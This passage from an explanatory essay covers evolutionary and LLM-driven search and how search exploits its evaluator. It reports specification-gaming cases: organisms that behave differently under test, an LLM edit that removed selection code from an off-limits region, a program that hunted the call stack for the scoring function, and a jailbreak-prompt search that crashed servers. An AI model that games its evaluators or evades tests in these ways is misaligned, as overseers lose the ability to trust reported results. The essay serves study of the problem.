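where μ₁ to μₖ are the k robots whose behaviour was most similar to x, including some from earlier generations. In the maze, "behaviour" meant the place where the robot ended up. Once several robots have ended in the same dead end, going there again earns little, and the search moves on to other parts of the maze.

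The researchers ran each method 40 times on each maze and counted a run as a failure if it had not succeeded after 250,000 attempts.

| What the search rewarded | Medium maze solved | Average attempts, medium maze | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending close to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Ending somewhere new | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 |

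On the hard maze, choosing parents by their distance to the goal worked no better than choosing them at random. Novelty search used the same kind of random mutation but succeeded because it kept different robots.

Novelty search still depended on people to check whether a robot had reached the goal and to choose end position as the measure of novelty. The maze walls also helped by limiting the number of new places to go. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could keep finding new places outside the maze, and novelty search lost most of its advantage.

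### Keeping the best of each type: MAP-Elites

Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune (2015) described a compromise in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides candidates into types and keeps the best of each type. The user first chooses some features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their possible values into a grid of cells. In each round, the algorithm picks a candidate from the grid, makes a changed copy, and measures the copy's score and features. The copy takes the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring candidate.

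In the box-clearing task, each cell could represent a range of heights to which a controller raises the arm. The controller that blocks the camera would score highest in the cell for high arms, but it could not replace the best controller that keeps the arm low. The owner would then have several solutions to compare.

The variety can also be useful later. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015) used MAP-Elites in a simulator to find about 13,000 ways for a six-legged robot to walk. They divided the gaits by how much the robot used each leg. When they damaged the real robot, it tried gaits from this collection and, in less than two minutes, found one that worked.

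AlphaEvolve combines ideas from MAP-Elites with "islands", separate populations that evolve largely on their own. Both methods keep weaker programs in the archive if those programs differ enough from the leading ones.

### Where the score gains come from

A high final score does not show whether a search discovered a new method or only adjusted a few numbers in an old one. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines this question using EvoTrace, a collection of 121 complete runs from four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The runs used five language models on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. Each run had 100 rounds, and together they produced 10,672 different programs.

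A language model sorted the edits into nine types, and one edit could belong to several. The most common type was tuning, or adjusting numerical settings, but other types were more likely to raise the score. Compared with the rest, edits that changed the program's basic structure had 1.55 times the odds of an improvement, and edits that made it more efficient had 1.61 times the odds. Edits that added an outside software library had 3.58 times the odds, but this figure is based on only 104 edits, and this was the only type where the model's labels agreed poorly with a human's. Tuning still mattered, since it was more common among record-setting edits than among edits in general.

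The searches also repeated themselves. In the median run, about 30% of the lines of code added were ones that an earlier edit in the same lineage had deleted. A deleted line that returned typically did so after five rounds, and the share of restored lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the systems use part of their budget on material they have already rejected. Some of that repetition may be worthwhile, because a line that was useless in one version of a program can be useful in the next, but counting identical lines cannot distinguish useful repetition from waste.

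Each run had 100 rounds, but the best program was typically only six edits away from the starting program in mathematics and four in competitive programming, so a person tracing how it came about has only a few edits to read. Most branches contributed nothing to the best program. Some of this waste is unavoidable, because nobody can tell beforehand which branch will produce it.

To test how much breakthroughs depended on luck, the researchers reran the original prompts for 36 of them ten more times each. The language model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. Much of the gain therefore came from the material the search had put in the prompt, which could have led to many different programs.

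In another experiment, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of a run, kept their structure, and adjusted only the numbers, using a standard optimization method and 24 tests per program. This improved 22 of them. They also compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best score from the whole evolutionary run, and 13 matched or beat it. One task was a version of the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle between any three of them is as large as possible. The evolutionary run reached 0.521, while tuning a program from the middle of the run reached 0.886. The sample is small and covers only mathematical tasks, but on those tasks the later rounds seem to have done what ordinary tuning could do with less computation.

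### Novelty and local refinement

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, found little sign that a reward for novelty helps language models, even though these models tend to propose familiar ideas and such a reward may help blind mutation. The researchers ran 15 language models through the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, including route planning, writing prompts and finding equations that fit data. Each model made 300 proposals per run, and the study analysed 72,000 in total.

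They defined a proposal's novelty as its distance from the most similar earlier one. For delivery routes, for example, the distance depended on which links between cities the two routes shared. Models with more novel proposals did not achieve better final scores. The successful models were "local refiners", which made frequent small improvements to programs that were already good. Weaker models jumped between distant ideas and occasionally made a breakthrough, followed by a long period without progress.

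The best predictor of the final score was how often a model's proposal beat the parents in its prompt. Adding this rate to a statistical model that already included the language model's initial ability and the size of its edits raised the explained variation in final scores from 20% to 37%. The link is partly built in, because a search that improves often will tend to finish with a high score. In a second experiment, which gives better evidence, Zhang and colleagues replaced a growing share of the proposals with ones from a model that was equally good at solving the task in one attempt but worse at refining. Performance fell sharply in route planning and in packing items into bins, and less consistently in prompt writing. They acknowledge that swapping models may have changed other things as well. They also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

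Generations with more novel proposals were more likely to produce a new record, but only if the proposals also stayed close together in the region of good solutions.

This is compatible with the maze result. Lehman and Stanley selected for novelty on a problem where the score led the search into dead ends, while Zhang and colleagues always selected for score and only measured the novelty of the proposals. A language model's edits are also based on the task and aimed at improving the parent, so its small edits succeed more often than random mutations. A model that only refines existing solutions could still get stuck on a problem where the score is deceptive.

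An experiment that used no score points to that risk. Picbreeder was a website where people evolved images by picking the ones they found interesting, and recognizable faces, animals and vehicles gradually appeared. In Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, AI agents picked the images instead. They kept returning to the same concepts and usually refined an existing idea where people would have made a larger leap. Giving the agents different personalities widened the search considerably, and some of these groups approached or matched the variety of the human collection.

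An evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs, so each proposal uses more tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process) than asking a language model for a fresh solution. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that one evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, about six times as many as an independent attempt.

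Earlier comparisons of evolutionary search with independent sampling had usually allowed both methods the same number of proposals. Oved and colleagues allowed them the same number of tokens and removed programs that had gamed the scoring. They tested three evolutionary systems against independent sampling on five tasks, for 15 comparisons in total. In 12 of them, evolution won by 5% or less, or was slightly behind. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it won by 23 to 28%. Oved and colleagues explain that refining a good program on this problem keeps producing gains for a long time. Independent sampling had almost stopped improving when the comparison ended, while evolution was still making progress, so allowing more tokens would probably favour evolution.

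### Machine-checked mathematics in 2026

By 2026 language models were producing proofs of major open problems. These proofs were often checked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. This final test is as strict as the Logic Theorist's exact match, but the generator is completely different. The laboratories have disclosed much more about the tests than about how their models arrived at the ideas.

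OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the company's system generated the mathematical arguments, while staff helped prepare the manuscripts and put the proofs into Lean. For a larger set of results, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) announced ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing power used, and statistics on the number of problems attempted. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The statistics on attempts matter because a laboratory that tries many problems and publishes its successes is also selecting among its results.

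Anthropic released more of the process for a result on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. According to *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026), a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where the function equals zero. That attempt failed, but Claude improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis. It initially doubted the finding and reached the final result after some encouraging prompts. An update to the post lists detailed transcripts of the process among the published documents.

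The best-known result of the autumn was the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. Given many conditions, each involving up to three true-or-false variables, the task is to decide whether some choice of values meets them all. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices. According to the hypothesis, any algorithm needs at least about 2^(cn) steps on the hardest cases, for some fixed c greater than zero. To refute it, an algorithm has to run in 2^(o(n)) steps, where o(n) grows more slowly than n, such as n divided by its logarithm.

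Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such algorithms on October 26, 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input, and that researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. It does not state how many approaches the model tried, whether it worked on several at once, or how it decided which to continue. So it is unclear whether the discovery process resembled AlphaEvolve's loop or one long chain of reasoning, and readers cannot judge how blind the proposals were. The website that hosts the paper labels the text as primarily AI-generated and lists human understanding of it as "some parts".

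AI also did much of the checking. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that AI models wrote the Lean proof and other instances of the same models reviewed it. AI models also compared the Lean version with the printed one. Lean checks the logic of the proof it receives, whoever wrote it, but not whether that proof matches the printed version.

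OpenAI presented its own refutation together with results in mathematics and physics. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes how the company asked outside experts to organize groups that would work on understanding them. Stefan Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, one of the first independent analyses, found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a bound that is weaker than the paper's but still subexponential. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. For it to do anything other than try every possibility, the input would need at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

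## How search exploits its evaluator

An evaluator measures only some properties of a candidate, so two candidates with the same measurements get the same score even if they differ in other ways. This is why the box-clearing software scored a blocked camera the same as a clear floor. An exploit is a candidate that scores well because of what the evaluator doesn't measure.

As with the camera trick, no part of the system has to understand the test. The generator varies both measured and unmeasured properties, and the search copies whatever scores well. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), an account of experiments with AlphaEvolve, therefore leaves it to mathematicians to design scores that reflect the mathematics they have in mind.

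### How an exploit spreads

Most of these searches build new candidates from old ones, so one exploit can produce many others. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) tested 12 simple versions of the language-model loop, each of which keeps 15 programs and drops the lowest-scoring one whenever a sixteenth is added. An exploit that outscores every genuine program therefore stays until 15 others outscore it.

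A program that scores highly by exploiting the evaluator becomes a parent more often than lower-scoring programs. Under one selection rule, the best program has a weight of 1/2, the second best 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. An exploit ranked first therefore has a roughly even chance of becoming a parent at each draw. The language model then works from that parent's text, so the children are likely to inherit the exploit.

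Sakarvadia and colleagues also found that new candidates became more alike as a run went on. They suspect this happens because the prompt repeatedly includes earlier programs. They measured this for candidates in general, not for exploits, but an exploit in the prompt would presumably spread the same way.

### Early cases

Douglas Lenat described one of the first known cases in *EURISKO* (1983). EURISKO was a program that invented heuristics, or rules of thumb, for making discoveries. Each heuristic had a worth score that rose when it contributed to something valuable. One new heuristic soon reached almost the highest possible score. Lenat watched it run and found that whenever another heuristic produced a valuable conjecture, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO assigned credit from that list without checking which heuristics had contributed.

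The repair was difficult because EURISKO's heuristics could change the program's own code, including any safeguard that Lenat added. He eventually set aside a small part of the code that the heuristics could not modify.

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit on a reprogrammable chip. The circuit had to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. It could use up to 100 logic cells and had no clock. After several thousand generations, it separated the tones almost perfectly. Some of its cells had no connection to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a fixed value. It relied on physical effects in that piece of silicon, and its performance dropped when he moved it to another part of the same chip.

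Thompson wanted to see what evolution would do with the chip's physics, and the circuit did the job he set, so this is not a clear case of specification gaming. But it has the same kind of gap, because the score measured performance on only one patch of one chip. In later work he scored each candidate on several chips at different temperatures.

The result of Jon Bird and Paul Layzell's experiment was further from its purpose (described in detail in *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, and deliberately left out the capacitors that engineers normally use to set its rhythm. The score rewarded any measurable output, a frequency of 25,000 cycles per second, and a steady rhythm. One circuit got a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly.

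The circuit was a radio receiver that used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. The evaluator sampled the output for only two milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the signals were steady enough over that time to score well. The evaluator also did not check whether the circuit itself generated the wave. A longer sample would probably have shown that the signals fluctuated, and shielding the circuit from radio waves would have removed them.

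### The digital evolution collection

Researchers used to share such stories mainly at conferences and over lunch. Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked for them on the field's mailing lists and received 90 submissions. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) includes 32 of them, from more than 50 researchers.

Lehman and colleagues called their 32 cases a "greatest hits" collection and did not count the experiments in which nothing odd happened, which limits what the collection can show about frequency. Some of the cases are also pleasant surprises, such as solutions better than the researchers expected or similar to ones found in nature. But Lehman and colleagues also point out that researchers usually fix a bug and move on without reporting it, so the published cases may be a small share of the total.

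In one case of automated program repair, an evolutionary algorithm repeatedly changed a faulty sorting program to make it pass its test. The test checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, but not whether the output still contained the original numbers. The algorithm produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

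In another experiment, the score measured how closely each program's output matched the correct answers, which the researchers had stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files when it ran. With nothing left to compare, the test gave perfect scores to that candidate and the others in its generation. The others benefited without inheriting the code that deleted the files, because all the candidates shared one set of files.

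In a third case, researchers were studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to prevent any mutation that made them copy faster. They added a check that ran each mutant in a separate test environment and discarded it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test environment gave the organisms different inputs from the main one, and mutants that stopped copying when they received the test inputs passed the check.

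Charles Ofria, one of the researchers, changed the test's inputs to resemble those of the main environment, but copying rates later rose again. The new organisms used random inputs to decide whether to perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some copied slowly during the test and quickly afterwards. The test removed the mutants it detected, and those it missed had more offspring.

### The 2026 sequel

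*AI Finds A Way* extends the earlier collection to the rest of machine learning, with 26 accounts, 16 of them newly documented, of work by more than 100 researchers. Like the earlier collection, it is limited as evidence of how often search exploits its evaluator, because its authors chose memorable cases and included successes, such as AlphaGo's unexpected moves in Go. It also retells two cases from the earlier collection, so adding the two totals would count those cases twice. It still shows the same kind of failure in systems with very different generators and evaluators.

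Rainbow Teaming searches for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, so that developers can find its weaknesses before attackers do. It uses MAP-Elites to keep the best attack of each type. The evaluator was a neural network that classified the model's answers, and each attack's score was the probability the network assigned to the answer being unsafe.

The search found some prompts that worked, but it also found prompts so unlike ordinary text that the classifier misclassified harmless answers as unsafe. Because these prompts scored well, the search kept them, and the archive filled with ineffective attacks. Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that the team replaced the classifier's score with a judge that compares answers. He described the judge as more resilient, which doesn't mean that no prompt can fool it.

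A system called ACES had a similar problem with labels. It uses one language model to write programming puzzles and another to label the skills each puzzle requires, and it aims to fill an archive that has a place for every combination of ten skills. In a test that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that listed difficult skills, even when the code was simple and unrelated to them. The labelling model repeated those skills in its labels, so the archive appeared varied when it was not. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code.

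Dharna and colleagues separate gaps in a score from gaps in the environment where candidates run. Their example of the second is a game of hide-and-seek in a physics simulator, with both teams trained by reinforcement learning. The score correctly rewarded hiders for staying hidden, but the playing area had no edges, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for leaving the area. Later, the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it over the hiders' walls, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps through the boundary at a particular angle, which put the ramps out of the seekers' reach.

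### Exploits in language-model search

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how small an exploit can be. When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it does not have to recompute them. This store, the key-value cache, can take up more memory than the model itself. The researchers used OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, to search for programs that decide which tokens to drop from the cache. They scored each program by how well the model could still do tasks such as finding facts in the text.

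The model scored 95.7 with its full cache. In two of four runs, the best program scored 95.6 while supposedly dropping 88% of the tokens. Poudel and colleagues found this suspicious, checked which tokens the programs kept, and found that the programs had kept all of them.

The original code selected the tokens with this instruction:

```
np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]
```

The first part moves the k best tokens to the end of the list, and `[-k:]` then keeps only those. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, k would be 120. The language model had removed `[-k:]`, so the programs returned all 1,000 tokens. The evaluator measured accuracy but did not count the tokens.

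The researchers made the evaluator reject any program that returned the wrong number, giving it no score instead of a low one. They also restored the missing code in the two programs and retested them. One scored 68.2, about the same as the better hand-designed methods. The other scored 27.0, worse than all five hand-designed methods in the comparison. The best program from the wider project scored 84.6.

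A longer run of 1,500 rounds had the same gap, and the exploit displaced a real discovery. By round 1,073, the search had found a program that scored 90.7 while dropping 83% of the tokens. At round 1,264, a program that kept every token scored 95.6 and became the new best. The search did not retain the earlier program, but the researchers recovered it from their records.

This time the missing code had been in a part of the file that comments marked as off limits. OpenEvolve did not enforce the comments, and its standard prompt did not mention them. Earlier in the run, the language model had also cut a protected list of 22 data fields to five. It therefore seems to have been changing code throughout the file, and the search kept the change that raised the score.

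The exploit in this run took advantage of the same gap in a different way. It did not bypass the repair, because the evaluator still did not count tokens. Poudel and colleagues propose that OpenEvolve reject any edit outside the permitted area, which is essentially what Lenat did with EURISKO.

Sakarvadia and colleagues found a more elaborate exploit in CloudCast, a task of sending data between cloud providers as cheaply as possible. The score is 1/(1 + cost), with the cost in dollars. Genuine programs reached about 0.010, or a cost of $99. Programs written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google language model, sometimes scored above 0.015, or a cost of less than $66.

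One high-scoring CloudCast program was supposed to work out a cheap route from the information it received. Instead, it searched the call stack, the computer's list of functions that are waiting for others to finish, for names containing "sim", "eval" or "runner". The function that scores the program is normally on that list because it called the program. The program tried to use the functions it found to score several possible answers before choosing the best. A company that used the program would have no scoring function for it to call.

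The researchers found this by reading the programs and then excluded every CloudCast result above 0.015. This repair is weak because programs can still access the scoring function, any exploit that scores lower is still accepted, and a genuine breakthrough that scores higher would be excluded. Running each candidate in a separate process that returns only its answer to the evaluator would prevent candidates from accessing the evaluator's call stack.

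*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind researchers used AlphaEvolve to search for better probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve generated and tested about 2,500 designs. A probe's accuracy depends partly on the random numbers used to start its training, and the researchers believe that a large early gain came from lucky starts. The winning designs improved less on new data than their scores had suggested. When scores are noisy and there are many candidates, a search can select lucky ones even if the evaluator has no loophole. The researchers reduced the effect of luck by training each design several times with different random numbers.

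The other problem arose in a separate search for prompts that would get past a model's safeguards. The evaluator counted a missing reply as a success. AlphaEvolve sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers running the model, so no reply came back. The researchers changed the evaluator to count a missing reply as a failure, which reduced the problem.

Mathematical evaluators have gaps too, as Georgiev and colleagues found. Some of their problems required a function to be positive everywhere, but a program can calculate its value at only a limited number of points. Suppose the program checks every hundredth between 0 and 1. The function cos(200πx) equals 1 at each of those points and −1 halfway between them, so it would pass despite being negative for half of the interval. Even if the program checked more points, a function could still be negative between them. Limiting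 how steep the function can be solves this problem. If the slope is never steeper than L and the points are a distance h apart, a value of at least Lh/2 at every point guarantees that the function never goes below zero.

Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models used in an experiment. They recommend robust evaluators in general but don't give a separate fix for each loophole.

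### Blind exploits and exploits that need code

Blind mutation could have produced most of these exploits. Random changes can delete five characters from a line of code, flip switches on a circuit board, make a prompt longer or adjust the numbers in a formula. Language models wrote the cache programs and the server-crashing prompts, but a much simpler generator could have found either exploit by chance.

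The CloudCast program, by contrast, had to open the call stack, search it for likely names and call the functions it found. Random edits would almost never combine those steps, and partly finished versions would score no higher, so the search would have nothing to guide it. The exploit required a generator that had learned how programmers usually name test code. The ACES comments also required a capable generator, one that could write convincing descriptions, but it did not have to read the evaluator's code.

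| Case | Could blind mutation reach it? | Repair | New exploit reported afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO's credit-taking heuristic | Yes, with access to the records | Code that heuristics could not change | No |
| Organisms that stopped copying when tested | Yes | Test inputs like the normal ones | Yes |
| Hide-and-seek without boundaries | Yes | Boundaries and a penalty | Yes |
| Prompts that fooled a classifier | Probably | A judge that compares answers | No |
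| False comments on puzzles | Very unlikely | Labelling model sees only the code | No |
| Cache programs that kept every token | Yes | Count the tokens | No |
| CloudCast programs that looked for the scorer | Very unlikely | Exclude scores above 0.015 | No |
| Prompts that crashed the server | Yes | Count a missing reply as a failure | No |

A "No" in the last column is weak evidence that a repair held, because many of the accounts end with the repair. The digital organisms and the hide-and-seek agents kept evolving or training long enough to find another exploit.

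The two kinds of exploit need different repairs. If blind mutation can find the exploit, the evaluator usually needs to measure the property it missed, such as the number of tokens. A generator that can read and write code can also exploit whatever the candidate program has access to while it runs, so the program must be kept from accessing the evaluator as well. The second kind can be easier to recognize, though, because a program that searches for functions called "eval" looks suspicious to anyone who reads it, whereas a missing `[-k:]` looks like an ordinary typo.

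It is not settled whether better generators lead to more exploitation. Dharna and colleagues argue that large pretrained models make the problem worse. They cite an agent that learned to play the dungeon game NetHack using rewards based on a language model's judgement of progress. Its task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The agent instead stayed on the first level and ate a mould that causes hallucinations, which randomly change how every monster on the screen looks. When a monster happened to look like the Oracle, the game's software counted the task as complete. The agent succeeded 40% of the time this way. Earlier algorithms had not found the trick, and the researchers suspect that theirs did because it explored more effectively.

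In an experiment with the building game Minecraft, prior training seems to have steered an agent away from an exploit. OpenAI first trained agents to imitate videos of people playing and then used reinforcement learning. An agent trained on a broad range of videos learned to make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it, which earned the reward but left it with nothing it could use. An agent trained only on the first minutes of games did not learn this exploit. The researchers think it had a stronger habit of crafting things properly. Poudel and colleagues likewise expect that models which reason before answering would be more likely to respect the protected parts of a file, though they did not test this. Prior knowledge can therefore make an exploit easier to reach or make the intended solution more likely, and these cases do not show which effect is usually larger.

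The language-model studies come a little closer to measuring how often exploits occur. Kramár and colleagues call surprising failures of this kind common but give no count. In the cache experiment, exploits occurred in two of four runs, but all four used the same faulty evaluator, so we can infer little from the result about searches with a better one.

All these figures also leave out exploits that nobody noticed. The cache programs stood out because they matched the score of the full cache, and the CloudCast programs because they beat every genuine solution by half. If a cache program had kept a few more tokens than allowed and scored 86 instead of 84, it would have looked like ordinary progress.

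## Why stronger selection magnifies scoring errors

An exploit does harm only if the system picks it, and the chance of that depends on how many options the system compares. The same mathematics applies to a search that runs real candidates and a planner that simulates plans, because both choose by a score that may be wrong.

### False acceptances

Suppose one candidate in a million solves a problem, and the verifier accepts every correct candidate but also accepts one in 10,000 wrong ones. On average, a million candidates then include one correct solution and about 100 wrong ones that pass, so only about 1% of the accepted candidates are correct.

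Bayes' theorem gives the general formula:

P(correct | accepted) = τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the share of candidates that are correct, τ is the chance that the verifier accepts a correct candidate, and f is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. With p = 0.000001, τ = 1 and f = 0.0001, only about 1% of accepted candidates are correct. If f falls to one in 100 million, about 99% are. For most accepted candidates to be correct, f must be smaller than p, so harder problems, which have a smaller p, need stricter verifiers. The same holds for a planner whose world model wrongly predicts success for one failing plan in 10,000.

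Generating more candidates does not improve this share. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, considers a system that draws N candidates and picks at random among those the verifier accepts. Its chance of ending up with a correct answer is

S_N = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N),

where a = τp is the chance that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and s = a + f(1 − p) is the chance that the verifier accepts it at all. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and leaves a/s, which is the Bayes result. For the example above, the formula gives:

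| Candidates | Perfect verifier | f = 1 in 100 million | f = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 63% | 1.0% |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.9% | 99% | 1.0% |

At 1,000 candidates, all three verifiers seem equally good, so a small trial would not show which one is bad. A similar gap appears in real data. The language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually produced a correct answer to 98% of a set of mathematics problems, but its most common answer was correct for only about 43%.

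Two independent checks, each with an error rate of one in 10,000, would together pass only one wrong candidate in 100 million, but real checks tend to share their mistakes. Iyengar looked at eight language models judging answers to mathematics problems, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. A majority vote rejects a wrong answer only if most of the judgements reject it. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of a single one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a proportionally larger increase. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine judgements cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by up to 4.8 percentage points.

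### Resampling with imperfect tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling in programming. Language models wrote many programs for each task, the benchmark's ordinary tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set of hidden tests showed which accepted programs worked. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. The ordinary tests missed the error because they contained only whole numbers.

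Programs that passed the ordinary tests were more likely to be wrong if a weaker model had written them. For some weak models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than the share GPT-4o got right on its first attempt, so these models could not match GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy however many attempts they made.

The rate of false acceptances also rose with the number of attempts, even though the attempts were independent. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. The rate rose steeply for some models and gradually for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. When they gave one point for a correct program and took away four for a wrong one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even if computing cost nothing. With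 a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts. This limit does not apply to proof checkers such as Lean, because they do not accept invalid proofs.

Iyengar found that the ordinary tests missed a larger share of the mistakes made by stronger models. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier result because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. If the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, these acceptance rates mean that about 3% of the strong model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. When the evaluator was a numerical score with a pass mark, Iyengar could remove the effect by setting a separate pass mark for each generator.

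### The optimizer's curse

Many systems choose the highest-scoring option instead of any option that passes. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that we should then expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. This is because choosing the highest estimate favours options whose errors happen to be positive. In the paper's simplest example, quoted on the reference page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, which is entirely error.

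The curse causes less disappointment when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their article replaced some faulty simulation results but confirmed this pattern.

Suppose instead that each candidate has a true value V and a score S = V + X, where X is the error. V and X are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. Since the two have the same distribution, a score of s is on average half value and half error. More generally,

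E[V | S = s] = s · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, and the highest of 10,000 averages 3.85. The scores here have a standard deviation of √2, so the winning scores average 3.55 and 5.45. The table also includes the case where the errors have nine times the variance of the true values.

| Candidates | Variance of errors | Winner's score | Its true value | Its error |
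|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| 100 | 9 | 7.93 | 0.79 | 7.14 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 12.18 | 1.22 | 10.96 |

When true value and scoring error have equal variances, choosing from a hundred times as many candidates raises both the winner's true value and the overestimate by 0.95. Stronger selection still helps, but the score overstates the winner's value by more.

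If the variances are known, multiplying each score by the ratio in the formula removes the overestimate. This changes the ranking only when some scores are less reliable than others. For example, a score of 4 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 2, while a score of 5 with an error variance of 9 shrinks to 0.5. Planners' scores often differ in reliability because world models tend to be less reliable about unfamiliar actions. Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which makes this kind of correction. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, a paper that largely overlapped with theirs used the same approach a year later.

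### Errors with heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. They are more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, where the chance of a large value falls more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this difference can determine whether selection helps. They considered candidates whose score exceeds a threshold t and let t grow. If the errors are independent of the true value and have sufficiently light tails, the expected true value of these candidates grows without limit, provided the true value has no upper limit. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true value, the expected true value approaches the average for all candidates, the same as with no selection.

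For example, suppose the true values are still normal with variance 1, but the chance that the error exceeds z is 1/z³ for any z above 1. A candidate could score above 10 because its true value is near 10, which has a chance of less than one in a billion billion, or because its error is near 10, which has a chance of about one in 1,000. Nearly every candidate that scores above 10 therefore has an ordinary true value and a huge error.

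| Score | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | about 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | about 0.04 |

The heavy-tailed errors in this example have a variance of only 0.75, no larger than that of the normal errors, but their rare extremes cause the harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the term "strong Goodhart's law" for cases like this one, where a higher score among the top candidates goes with a lower true value.

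Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in reward models, which are neural networks that score a language model's answers in place of a person. The scores of 16,000 ordinary answers looked approximately normally distributed. Results for random text were less clear, but they concluded that the models they tested were probably light-tailed. They also note that a score with a fixed upper limit prevents the catastrophic case.

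These results assume that errors are independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues think is unlikely in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers definitions that do not need this assumption. The camera trick violates the assumption in the most harmful way, because the controller receives its ten undeserved points for an action that clears no boxes.

### Best-of-N and distance from the generator

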